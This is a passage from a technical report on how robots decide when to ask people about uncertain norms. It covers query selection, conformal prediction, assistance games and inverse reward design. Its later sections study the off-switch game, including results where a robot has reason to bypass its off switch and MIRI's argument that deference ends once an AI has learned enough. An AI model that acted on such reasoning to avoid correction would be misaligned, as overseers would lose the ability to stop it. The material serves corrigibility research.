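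Suppose a robot's known safe route takes 10 minutes. A route across a carpet would take 3 minutes and a route through a closed door would take 5, but the robot can ask the user about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids it but would have allowed the door, which wastes 5 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids it but would have allowed the carpet, which wastes 7. Minimax regret therefore favours asking about the carpet. But if users allow robots on carpets 10% of the time and let them open doors 90% of the time, asking about the carpet saves only 0.7 minutes on average, while asking about the door saves 4.5.

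Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each. It always found a question as good as the one from an exhaustive search, and it ran much faster than that search as k, the number of features the robot could ask about, grew. A greedy method, which adds one feature at a time, did almost as well for small k but did worse for larger k. The gap was widest when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features, and the choice of method hardly mattered when it could ask about nearly all of them.

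The greedy method also wasted questions. In one version, the user might let the robot open a door only if it closed the door afterwards. The greedy robot asked whether it could open the door and whether it had to close it. Closing the door takes one extra step, so permission to leave it open is worth little. The minimax-regret robot asked about the door and the carpet.

### Finding an acceptable plan or proving that none exists

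The minimax-regret method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) considers a robot that doesn't have a safe plan yet. The robot asks about one feature at a time, trying to use as few questions as possible, until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one. Unlike the robot in the minimax-regret method, it has a probability that the user will permit each change.

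In one of their examples, two routes lead to a switch. Both change the same feature, say a door, and each also changes a feature of its own, say a carpet on one route and a box on the other. The user permits changing the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. A robot that picks the route most likely to be safe, and asks first about the change on that route most likely to be permitted, starts with the carpet or the box and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes.

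To find such questions, the robot keeps two lists:

- The changes each route requires: {door, carpet} and {door, box}. Once the user has refused at least one change in every set, no safe route exists.
- The smallest combinations of refusals that would block every route: {door} and {carpet, box}. Once the user has permitted at least one change in every set, the robot has a safe route.

Each answer can cross sets off one of the lists. The robot scores a feature by the share of each list that it expects the answer to cross off. Refusing the door would cross off the whole list of routes, and permitting it would cross off half the list of blocking combinations, so the door scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.75. The carpet scores 0.4 × ½ + 0.6 × ½ = 0.5.

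This score can mislead the robot when a safe route is unlikely. If the user permits the door with probability 0.9 but the carpet and the box with only 0.1 each, the score still ranks the door highest, and the robot needs 2.71 questions on average. Zhang and colleagues have a second rule, which estimates how many questions will remain after each answer. With this rule, the robot asks about the carpet or the box first and needs 2.09 questions on average.

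They tested both rules on small grids with 10, 12 or 14 carpets, using 200 random layouts for each number of carpets. Both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, and the second came closer. With 14 carpets, computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, far longer than either rule took. They could not compute the exact optimum on a larger grid with 40 carpets, so they compared the rules with an oracle given all the answers in advance. The second rule again came closer.

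If the invigilator refuses speech, text and a tap on the recipient's shoulder, a delivery robot could use the proof that no acceptable plan exists to stop asking and tell the sender that the message has to wait. However, the method assumes that the robot can't learn about one feature from an answer about another. At an exam, phones are more likely to be forbidden if speech is, so a robot that ignored this connection would ask more questions than it needed to.

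### Asking when several options remain

A robot can also use conformal prediction, which an earlier section applied to recognising rooms, to decide when to ask. It acts if its set contains only one option and asks if there are several. Ren and colleagues used this method in KnowNo (2023), where a robot uses a language model to reason about plans written in words and asks for help when it is too uncertain which plan the user wants.

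As in room recognition, the robot scores each option as one minus its probability and keeps every option that scores no higher than a cut-off. With N calibration examples and an acceptable error rate α, the exact cut-off is the kth smallest calibration score, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 39 rooms and an α of 5%, it is the 38th smallest score.

The guarantee comes from ranking the rooms' scores. If a new room comes from the same distribution as the other 39, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks. It has a 38/40, or 95%, chance of being among the lowest 38, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are poor, but the sets are then larger and the robot asks more often.

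With fewer than 19 examples, the robot can guarantee 95% only by keeping every option. If the college wanted a separate guarantee for exams, it would need recordings of at least 19 exams. Exams make up 2% of visits, so collecting these would take about 950 visits.

The guarantee can fail if conditions change after calibration. A robot calibrated in October, when exams are rare, may leave the correct context out of its sets too often in June. The guarantee also fails if the true context is missing from the robot's list, and it doesn't cover mistakes by the person who answers.

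A more basic limitation is that the rule ignores the loss from each choice. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85, so the robot keeps any context with a probability of at least 0.15. In the silent room only the break remains, and a robot that follows its set speaks without asking, at an expected loss of 5, although a correct answer would have been worth 3.6. The rule can also lead to needless questions. A robot that cannot rule out either an exam or a lecture would ask which it was, even if both required silence and the answer could not change what it did. Designers can avoid needless questions by putting actions in the set instead of contexts, but they still have to compare losses to avoid missing important questions.

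### When to act, ask or learn

A robot may also understand a request and be unable to carry it out, a case that KnowNo does not cover. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, combine both kinds of doubt in a robot arm. The arm's controller proposes ten possible movements. A learned model predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words and gives each a probability. It also gives a probability to "none of the above". Conformal prediction then reduces the options to a set:

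- If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains more than one option, the robot asks the user what they meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over the controls, and later trains on the corrections.

Each choice affects what the robot sees next, so the steps of a task are not independent examples, and Yuan and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. A task's score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any step. With the chosen probability, the resulting sets of options should contain all the correct ones, which encourages the robot to ask instead of guessing between two plausible readings.

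They also changed how the model arrives at its probabilities. Suppose a user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. A model asked directly will choose that hole and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues have the model first list the user's possible intentions with their probabilities, then judge the movements under each one:

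P(option) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

The same sum would work at the door, with the exam and the break in place of the intentions.

For calibration, Yuan and colleagues used 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them ambiguous, and aimed for sets that were right 85% of the time. They tested one task in simulation, placing a nut on a peg, and two on a real arm, sorting a cup into one of two bins and fitting a table leg into a hole. Listing intentions gave the best balance between including the correct options and avoiding needless questions. When the model reasoned step by step instead, it classified nearly everything as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked almost every time.

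In the cup task, an earlier system without calibration had a higher success rate than the arm's ordinary controller, by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the gain from asking questions is three more successful trials.

Yuan and colleagues also measured human effort, as the share of steps at which a person had to help.

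| Task | Act, ask or learn | A person watches and steps in | The robot asks for help when its controllers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Table leg | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

They counted a question as a single step, because answering is easier than steering a robot arm. That is reasonable for someone standing at a workbench, but it would be far too low for an invigilator. If each question counted as more steps, the advantage over having a person watch and step in could disappear in the table-leg task.

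A robot can make a question easier to answer by suggesting a likely reply. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that observes which tasks a user does alone and which they hand over. When a request is vague, the robot generates possible tasks, scores each by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the estimated chance that this user would want help with it, and proposes the one with the highest score. In the paper's example, a university receptionist tells the robot to assist a student. The robot suggests escorting the student to the washroom, because the receptionist tends to ask for help with tasks that involve walking.

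A user's habits are evidence of what the user wants, which is already clear when the robot is at the door. They don't reveal what the people in the room would accept. The robot also transcribes and stores the user's conversations, which many communities would consider a breach of privacy.

### Pepper's three questions

The robot Pepper asked people about norms directly. Ayub and Wagner gave it six actions to ask about: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. At each location, it asked up to three randomly chosen questions aloud, and the exchange took about ten seconds. Ayub and Wagner limited the questions to avoid annoying people, but chose the number three arbitrarily. They assumed that every answer was correct.

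Choosing questions at random uses this limit inefficiently. With three questions about six actions, Pepper had only an even chance of asking about the one it needed next. It never learned whether it could walk in a classroom, a library or a kitchen. Some questions were also of little use. A robot at our door learns nothing useful by asking whether it may be quiet, because silence is permitted in both an exam and a break. It needs to know whether silence is required, but all of Pepper's questions were about permission.

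The answers also varied within a category. Pepper's stored intervals show that the experimenter said yes at one location and no at the other for six combinations of action and type of place, including being quiet in an office. An answer about one place may therefore not apply to another of the same type.

Ayub and Wagner's study shows that a robot can collect answers quickly. They left having the robot act on those answers to future work, so the study does not show whether the answers improve its behaviour.

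### Whom to ask

The person who is right most often is not always the best one to ask. Suppose the sender of the message always recognises a break but, eager for the delivery, also says "break" during half of all exams, and so is wrong in 5% of silent rooms. A cautious porter always recognises an exam but mistakes 30% of breaks for one, and so is wrong in 27% of silent rooms. For the robot without a screen, the sender's answer is worth 1.1 and the porter's is worth 2.52, because the sender's mistakes lead to interrupted exams, while the porter's only delay messages.

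The robot should also distinguish knowledge from authority. A passer-by who has seen the timetable can report that an exam is in progress, but only someone in charge of the room, such as the invigilator, can permit an interruption. The wording of the question therefore matters, because it determines whether the robot is requesting a fact or a decision. If it asks "Is this an exam?", it can learn which whole set of norms to adopt. If it asks "May I speak?", the answer resolves its doubt about both the context and the norm for that one action, but it doesn't learn the rules on phones or notes.

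There is little research on how a robot should identify the person with authority. Wen (2023) developed a norm system in which a robot uses people's roles to reason and to explain its decisions. A robot with such a system could store the fact that invigilators decide who speaks in an exam. It would still have to recognise the invigilator and decide what to do if the invigilator and the sender disagreed. Zhang and colleagues leave the case of a robot that answers to several users for future work.

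How long an answer stays useful also depends on what the robot asked. If a reliable person says that an exam is in progress, the robot's belief that it is still in progress falls from 1 to 0.51 within half an hour, because the exam may have ended. An answer about a norm, such as whether candidates accept a lit screen, may hold for years. If asking adds 1 to the robot's loss and the answer reduces the loss by 0.1 per visit, ten visits offset the loss from asking.

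### When the question itself breaks a norm

Asking a question is also an action, so the norms of the room apply to it. The robot doesn't know which norms those are, so it has to estimate how bad it would be to ask in each context it might be in, just as it does for speaking.

| How the robot asks | Cost in an exam | Cost in a break | Expected cost at a belief of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloud from the doorway | 50 | 1 | 5.9 |
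| Whispering to the person nearest the door | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Speaking to someone in the corridor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The robot should never ask aloud from the doorway, because even a perfect answer is worth only 3.6. Whispering is worthwhile only if the robot has no screen. The corridor is the best place to ask if someone there knows the answer.

The robot could also display its question on the screen, but this would distract the candidates about as much as displaying the message. It should therefore display the message, because that completes the delivery.

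If nobody replies, the robot should treat the missing reply as evidence about its context and fall back on its cautious default. Suppose people ignore a whispered question 80% of the time in an exam and 10% of the time in a break. If the robot gave an exam a probability of 0.10 before asking, getting no reply raises that to 0.47. If it is in an exam, asking until someone answers would disturb the exam repeatedly.

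### What a question implies

A question can also suggest that the robot is willing to do something wrong. In three papers, Jackson and Williams examined robots that ask for clarification as soon as an instruction is ambiguous, before checking whether the instruction is acceptable. If someone tells such a robot to punch a student, and it asks which student, it appears willing to punch at least one of them. Even if it then refuses to punch the student the speaker names, it still gives the impression that it would have punched a different one.

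In *Robot*, Jackson and Williams (2018) tested this with 60 Americans recruited online. Participants read about a robot with two important laboratory computers in front of it. They rated on a seven-point scale whether it was permissible for the robot to destroy one, and whether the robot would think it was. Next, 31 of them read an exchange in which a person told the robot to destroy the computer and the robot asked whether to destroy the left or the right one. The other 29 read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Everyone then answered the two questions again.

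The question about destroying a computer made people more inclined to think that the robot considered this permissible, and to consider it permissible themselves. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The Bayes factors for a difference between the groups were about 9,400 for the robot's supposed view and 107 for the participants' own. These figures measure the strength of the evidence for the effects, not the size of the effects. Jackson and Williams add that participants may have inferred something other than a weaker norm, such as that the robot knew the computers were unimportant.

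Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, repeated the experiment with videos of a Pepper robot asking which of two computers to knock over, and again found both effects. Neither study followed people beyond the session, so the results don't show whether a norm stays weaker afterwards.

In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2022) propose checking every reading of an instruction before asking for clarification. The robot simulates each reading and discards those that are forbidden or that it cannot carry out. If several remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it says it assumes the speaker meant that one, and proceeds. If none remain, it explains why it will not comply. In an experiment with human participants, this approach reduced both problems.

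The method works when the robot knows which norms apply. At the door, the robot cannot simply discard the interpretation in which it speaks, since speech is fine if the room is on a break. It should ask "Is an exam in progress?" before it asks "Should I read the message to everyone or only to the recipient?", because the second question implies that the robot will speak in either case. The experiments used acts that were wrong under every interpretation, and nobody seems to have tested whether asking for permission to speak in an exam weakens the norm of silence.

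### Contexts that people negotiate

So far, this report has treated the context as a fact that the robot has to find out. One objection is that people partly negotiate contexts as they go, so sometimes there is no context yet to detect. On this view, a robot cannot store all the relevant norms, because how they apply depends on cues in the surroundings and on what people and robots work out together.

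Suppose a robot is in an exam room after time is up. The invigilator is collecting the papers, some candidates have begun to whisper, and nobody has said whether talking is allowed. A better camera would not help the robot determine whether this still counts as an exam. If the robot asks whether talking is allowed and the invigilator says "go ahead, but keep it short", the invigilator is giving a permission that did not exist before.

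Asking partly answers this objection, because it lets someone with authority settle the matter. But the robot has to accept replies that are not on its list, such as "wait two minutes". The system that Yuan and colleagues built partly does this by rewriting the instruction in light of the user's answer and then evaluating its options again. The formula for the value of an answer is more limited, because it fixes the possible contexts and their losses before anyone replies. It therefore leaves out the benefit of a reply that makes a new option acceptable.

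Asking a single question also leaves most people out of the decision. The invigilator's permission is enough for the robot to start speaking, but the candidates who are still checking their names on their papers had no say in it. If they object when the robot starts to speak, it should stop, even though it has permission. The negotiation over the context continues after the first reply, so the robot should not treat that reply as final.

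The experiments by Jackson and Williams give the objection some support, since a robot's question changed what people considered permissible. A robot that asks whether it may speak can therefore influence the room's norms. However, the objection applies more in some contexts than in others. Halfway through a timetabled exam, neither the robot nor a candidate can negotiate an end to the silence, and the robot can rely on what it detects. It has most reason to ask, and to leave the reply open, at the beginning and end of an exam, when the people in the room may also be undecided about which norms apply.

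## How this relates to uncertainty about the objective

The robot at the door knows that its job is to deliver a message, and is unsure only about the room. Research on AI safety has concentrated instead on robots that may see their surroundings perfectly well but do not know their objective, which is what the people they work for want them to achieve. Researchers usually write an objective as a reward function, which gives every outcome a number. Much of the mathematics is the same for both kinds of uncertainty, so several results about unknown objectives apply to the robot at the door almost unchanged, though others do not.

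### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, which both can see, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ is a reward parameter that only the human knows. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it as it watches the human act.

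| Assistance game | Robot at the door |
|---|---|
| The reward parameter θ | The context, exam or break |
| The prior over θ | The share of past visits that fell during exams |
| What the human does | Silence, a notice, a reply to a question |
| The belief over θ | The belief over contexts |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot can act optimally using only the current state and its belief about θ, without a record of the events that led to that belief. The robot at the door can likewise work from its belief over contexts without storing every past observation.

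The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. The person first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If θ is 0.51, a person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that expected this, and initially considered every θ equally likely, would estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips. These would be worth 45.9 to the person, while 50 of each item would be worth 50. The person should therefore make one paperclip and one staple, which are worth 0.02 less than two paperclips, to show the robot that they value the two items almost equally.

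A robot can treat a notice that an invigilator pins to the exam room door as much stronger evidence than the candidates' silence. The invigilator put up the notice to inform whoever reads it, whereas the candidates are silent for their own reasons.

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰, in which an assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. With a standard learning method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost reward. The researchers then used a neural network to predict the player's next moves and the reward, and a search procedure to choose the assistant's actions based on those predictions.

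With a simulated player, this assistant cut the player's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert cut them only to 241. Human players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When a player knocked one block off a wall that was too high, the new assistant often removed the others.

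The result is encouraging for the door example, where the robot's problem also divides into estimating something hidden and acting on the estimate. But the plan of the house stays the same throughout a game, and only the player's wishes matter. In a college room, the hidden context can change while the robot is working, and the robot has to consider more than one person's wishes.

### The off-switch game at the door

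*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a robot will let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the robot's uncertainty by having Nature choose what the action is worth. For the robot at the door, Nature would choose between an exam and a break.

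Let U be how much better it is to speak than to stay silent. With the violation costs used so far, U is +4 in a break and −50 in an exam. Switching off here means staying silent.

| Option | Break (probability 0.90) | Exam (probability 0.10) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speak at once | +4 | −50 | −1.4 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who knows the context | +4 | 0 | 3.6 |

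The robot should defer. Its incentive to do so is the worth of deferring minus the worth of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here E is the average under the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead. The incentive at the door is 3.6 − 0 = 3.6, the same as the value of a perfect answer in the silent room. The two are equal because the robot learns from the person's decision whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always makes the right choice, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. They compare this theorem to the one that free information never has negative value.

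This holds even for a confident robot. Before it looks in, the robot assigns a probability of 0.02 to there being an exam, so speaking at once is worth 2.92 and deferring is worth 3.92. The incentive to defer is now 1, but asking someone in the corridor carries a penalty of 1, so the robot does no better by asking than by speaking at once. The theorem assumes that deferring carries no penalty, and Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results need this assumption.

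People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who errs mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A person with a β near zero is always right, and one with a very large β is guessing. With a β of 10, the person wrongly forbids speech in 40% of breaks but permits it in fewer than 1% of exams, and deferring is worth 2.1. With a β of 100, the person permits speech in 38% of exams, and deferring is worth −0.05, slightly less than silence, so the robot should keep quiet without asking. In the paper's example, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

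*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, when a person has limited reasoning ability, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what that person wants. The paper warns against building robots on learned models that don't account for their own uncertainty. At the door, a scene classifier that assigned probability 1 to a break would give the robot no reason to consult anyone.

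Designers can't solve this by making a robot doubt everything. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

### Mishearing the answer and refusing to listen

A robot that asks the right person may still mishear the reply. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes Rob, an AI assistant that could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. If Rob proposes the hotel and Alice decides, she accepts with probability 0.9, and the bookings she accepts are worth 45 on average, so the expected value is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

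Rob gains so little by deferring that a small chance of mishearing the answer can erase the advantage. If Rob confuses yes and no with probability e, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e, which is less than 40 once e is above about 1.2%. At the door, deferring is worth 3.6 − 8.6e, and it remains better than silence until the robot mishears 42% of the answers. Deferring tolerates more errors at the door because a wrong guess there would do serious harm, whereas Rob is likely to be right and loses little by booking a hotel that Alice dislikes.

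Neth also points out that some agents have reason to avoid information. The theorem about free information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real machines can only approximate it. The theorem can also fail under decision rules that allow for imprecise probabilities, which matters for a robot that stores belief intervals.

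Suppose a stranger offers to tell the robot whether there is an exam, and the robot doesn't know whether the stranger is always right, always wrong, or anything in between. After either reply, the probability of an exam could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A robot that judges each action by its worst expected loss would rate silence at 3.6 before the reply and at 4 afterwards, so it would prefer not to hear the reply, even though it would stay silent in both cases. Designers who use probability intervals therefore need to check that the robot doesn't avoid asking for this reason.

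### When the person knows no more than the robot

Suppose the robot defers to a passer-by who looks through the same door and sees the same thirty silent people. The passer-by also puts the probability of an exam at 0.10 and, using the college's costs, tells the robot to keep quiet. Deferring is then worth 0, the same as silence, so the gain of 3.6 disappears.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves this in general. If the person's observations add nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot never defers to the person. There is also an optimal pair in which the robot always defers if its observations add nothing to the person's. Even though the paper assumes that the person and the robot share the same goal and reason perfectly, the robot can still have a reason to bypass its off switch.

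Cases are harder when the person and the assistant each know something the other does not. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

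| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average worth is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected worth is then 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only with modern code. When asked, the person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected worth rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

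Garber and colleagues construct a case in which the assistant should defer less to a better-informed person. There are now three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. Type A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and type B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always defer, for an expected worth of 1. If the person can see the full number, the assistant should run type A at once and defer only with type B, for an expected worth of 4/3. By deferring only with type B, the assistant in effect tells the person which type of code it has, so the person can refuse type B on version 1.0, the one combination that does great damage.

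At the door, the invigilator knows the context, and the robot knows what the message says. If the message is about a gas leak, the invigilator's general policy of refusing interruptions is a poor guide. The robot can avoid this problem by telling the invigilator what the message is about. Garber and colleagues show that a robot that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Partial communication is less reliable, and in some of their games, giving the assistant one more possible message makes it switch from always deferring to almost never deferring.

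### A stated reward is evidence about what its designer wanted

Another line of work starts from a written objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function does not penalise, and if it follows the function literally, it drives into the lava.

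They propose that the robot should treat Alice's function as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. In their model, rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the time spent on each terrain. The probability that a designer whose true weights are w* writes down the weights w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β E[w* · φ])

Here φ is the list of feature totals that the robot produces in the training environment when it follows w̃, and E is the average over its possible routes. A larger β means a more careful designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer w* from w̃. Since no route in training crosses lava, every possible weight on lava explains Alice's choice equally well, so the robot remains uncertain about that weight.

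Averaging over the possible rewards would discard this knowledge, because it leads to the same plan as using the average reward. The robot instead picks the route that does best under the worst of a sample of possible reward functions. In tests on small grids, it avoided lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no feature identifying lava. It did worse when software first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because its inference then relied on those labels. A robot that took Alice's function literally also did worse there, since the software sometimes labelled lava as the target. A context classifier whose only categories are exams and breaks can hide an unfamiliar situation in the same way.

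The same idea applies to norms that a robot learns in one context and uses in another. Suppose the college tells the robot to speak unless there is an exam, and engineers test the instruction only during exams and breaks. A broader rule, that the robot may speak unless people are keeping silent together, would have produced the same behaviour in every test, so the engineers can't tell from the tests which rule the college meant. If the robot thinks the two rules are equally likely and encounters a minute's silence, speaking has an expected loss of 0.5 × 50 = 25, and staying silent has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The robot can stay silent without knowing what a minute's silence is, provided it notices that the situation is unlike those in the tests.

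Worst-case planning also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. Applied to norms, the same policy would make a robot avoid many acceptable actions, because many permissions carry over from one context to another. In the detection experiment, people accepted about two thirds of the actions that came from other scenes.

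The two problems also differ in who determines the right answer. Alice is the authority on whether she wanted her robot to avoid lava. The people who taught a robot its norms in a classroom have no such authority over a chapel, because the chapel's own community decides what is allowed there. The robot might work out exactly what its teachers had in mind and still be wrong about the chapel.

### Asking only about the rewards that matter

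A robot can also ask people about their objective. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, start with a lower and an upper bound on each reward. The robot computes the plan with the smallest maximum regret over all rewards within the bounds, then asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain reward is at least 60. Each answer halves one interval, and the robot stops when the maximum regret is low enough.

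Suppose the college gives only ranges for the penalties: 20 to 100 for interrupting an exam, 2 to 6 for withholding a message during a break, and 0 to 200 for scratching a desk. If the robot puts the probability of an exam at 0.10, the expected penalty is between 2 and 10 for speaking and between 1.8 and 5.4 for staying silent. The maximum regret is 8.2 for speaking and 3.4 for staying silent, so a robot that minimizes maximum regret would stay silent for now.

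Asking about scratched desks would be useless, even though that interval is the widest, because neither plan scratches a desk. Regan and Boutilier multiply the width of each interval by how often the current plan, or the rival plan that makes it look worst, would incur that reward. The products here are 0 for desks, 80 × 0.10 = 8 for exams and 4 × 0.90 = 3.6 for breaks. Exams have the largest product, so the robot asks whether the penalty for interrupting an exam is at least 60. If the answer is yes, the expected penalty is at least 6 for speaking and at most 5.4 for silence, so silence is better and the robot can stop asking.

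In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this method found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 questions on average. About 68% of the original uncertainty remained, measured by the total width of the intervals. Always halving the widest interval reduced that total to about 16% but lowered regret more slowly. In a larger problem of assigning computing resources to two servers, Regan and Boutilier needed to ask about only 12% of the rewards to bring regret almost to zero. A computer answered the questions without error in these experiments, so the method would probably need more questions if people answered them.

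### Facts and wishes

Regan and Boutilier remark that a machine can observe how the world changes but can rarely observe a reward. This is the first weakness in the analogy with contexts. A robot can tell whether an exam is under way from a timetable, a notice or the sight of an invigilator, without working out what anyone wants. Evidence about an objective always comes through people's choices or words, which the robot has to interpret with a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, more data may only make the robot more confident in the wrong objective.

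The door example also differs from the formal definition of the basic assistance game, in which both players see the state of the world and θ is hidden. At the door, the robot knows the reward but not the full state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention in a footnote that a robot that knows exactly what a person wants may still choose disastrously if it lacks a fact that the person has. The robot at the door is in that position. It knows both costs and still gains 3.6 by deferring, so the gain does not depend on doubt about the objective.

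Contexts also change, while the objective θ stays fixed in these models. A robot can accumulate evidence about θ for years, but its belief about an exam becomes outdated within an hour, as the earlier example of returning after half an hour showed.

### Other people in the room

In an assistance game with one person, other people's interests count only as far as that person cares about them. Suppose the robot serves only the sender of the message, and knows for certain that the sender gains 4 from a delivery in any context and does not mind interrupting exams. Speaking is then worth 4 in every context, and deferring to the sender adds nothing because the sender would always agree. The robot would interrupt every exam it came to, and this would be the optimal plan in the game.

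Norms exist partly to prevent this, by protecting the candidates whether or not the sender cares about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest extending assistance games to groups of people with competing objectives. This would include the candidates, but it would also raise the problems of comparing the burdens on different people and discouraging them from exaggerating.

Approval also means something different when a norm applies. In the off-switch game, a person who lets the robot go ahead shows that the action serves their interests. If the sender says "read it out even if there's an exam", the robot learns that the sender wants the norm broken, but not whether the college permits it. A robot that treated every instruction from its owner as evidence about norms would gradually conclude that no norms applied.

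Sometimes the owner is right to want a norm broken, for instance to warn the room about a fire. The robot can allow for this by treating its uncertainty about what the owner wants separately from its uncertainty about the context, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan subtract expected violation costs from reward. Suppose a delivery in a break is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0 to the sender, and a delivery during an exam is worth nothing and has a violation cost of 50 for the college. The average worth in a break is still 4, so speaking at once is worth −1.4, as before.

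The robot could now ask the sender how much the message matters. If the message is worth 8, speaking is worth 0.90 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. If it is worth nothing, the robot stays silent. The sender's answer is therefore worth 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 on average, while the invigilator's answer about the context is worth 3.6. After hearing from the invigilator, the robot gains nothing by asking the sender, because an unimportant message does no harm during a break. A robot that treated both doubts as one unknown reward could miss that it should ask different people about them.

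### When the true possibility is missing from the list

Both approaches fail badly when the truth is not among the possibilities the robot considers. At the minute's silence, a robot that knows only exams and breaks assigns a probability of 99.8% to a break. Deferring would then gain only 0.002 × 50 = 0.1, far less than the loss from asking. The missing context therefore leads the robot to the wrong action and also removes its reason to check.

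The same failure can occur when a robot is uncertain about its objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method works only if the robot's hypotheses include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. For instance, if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would capture what Alice wants. The Minecraft assistant had an advantage because it was tested on new houses from the same collection as its training houses.

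A context missing from the robot's list is easier to notice than a missing objective. The scene may fit every known context badly, and the robot can check for that before it acts. A missing objective may show up only when the robot acts and people object in ways that none of its hypotheses explain.

### Does deference end once the robot has learned enough?

A robot that defers to people because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call this the problem of fully updated deference. They argue that an uncertain robot can do better than let people correct it. It can study them until it has learned all it can about what they want, and then it has no further reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the resulting dispute with Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which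 developed assistance games. In the post's example, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

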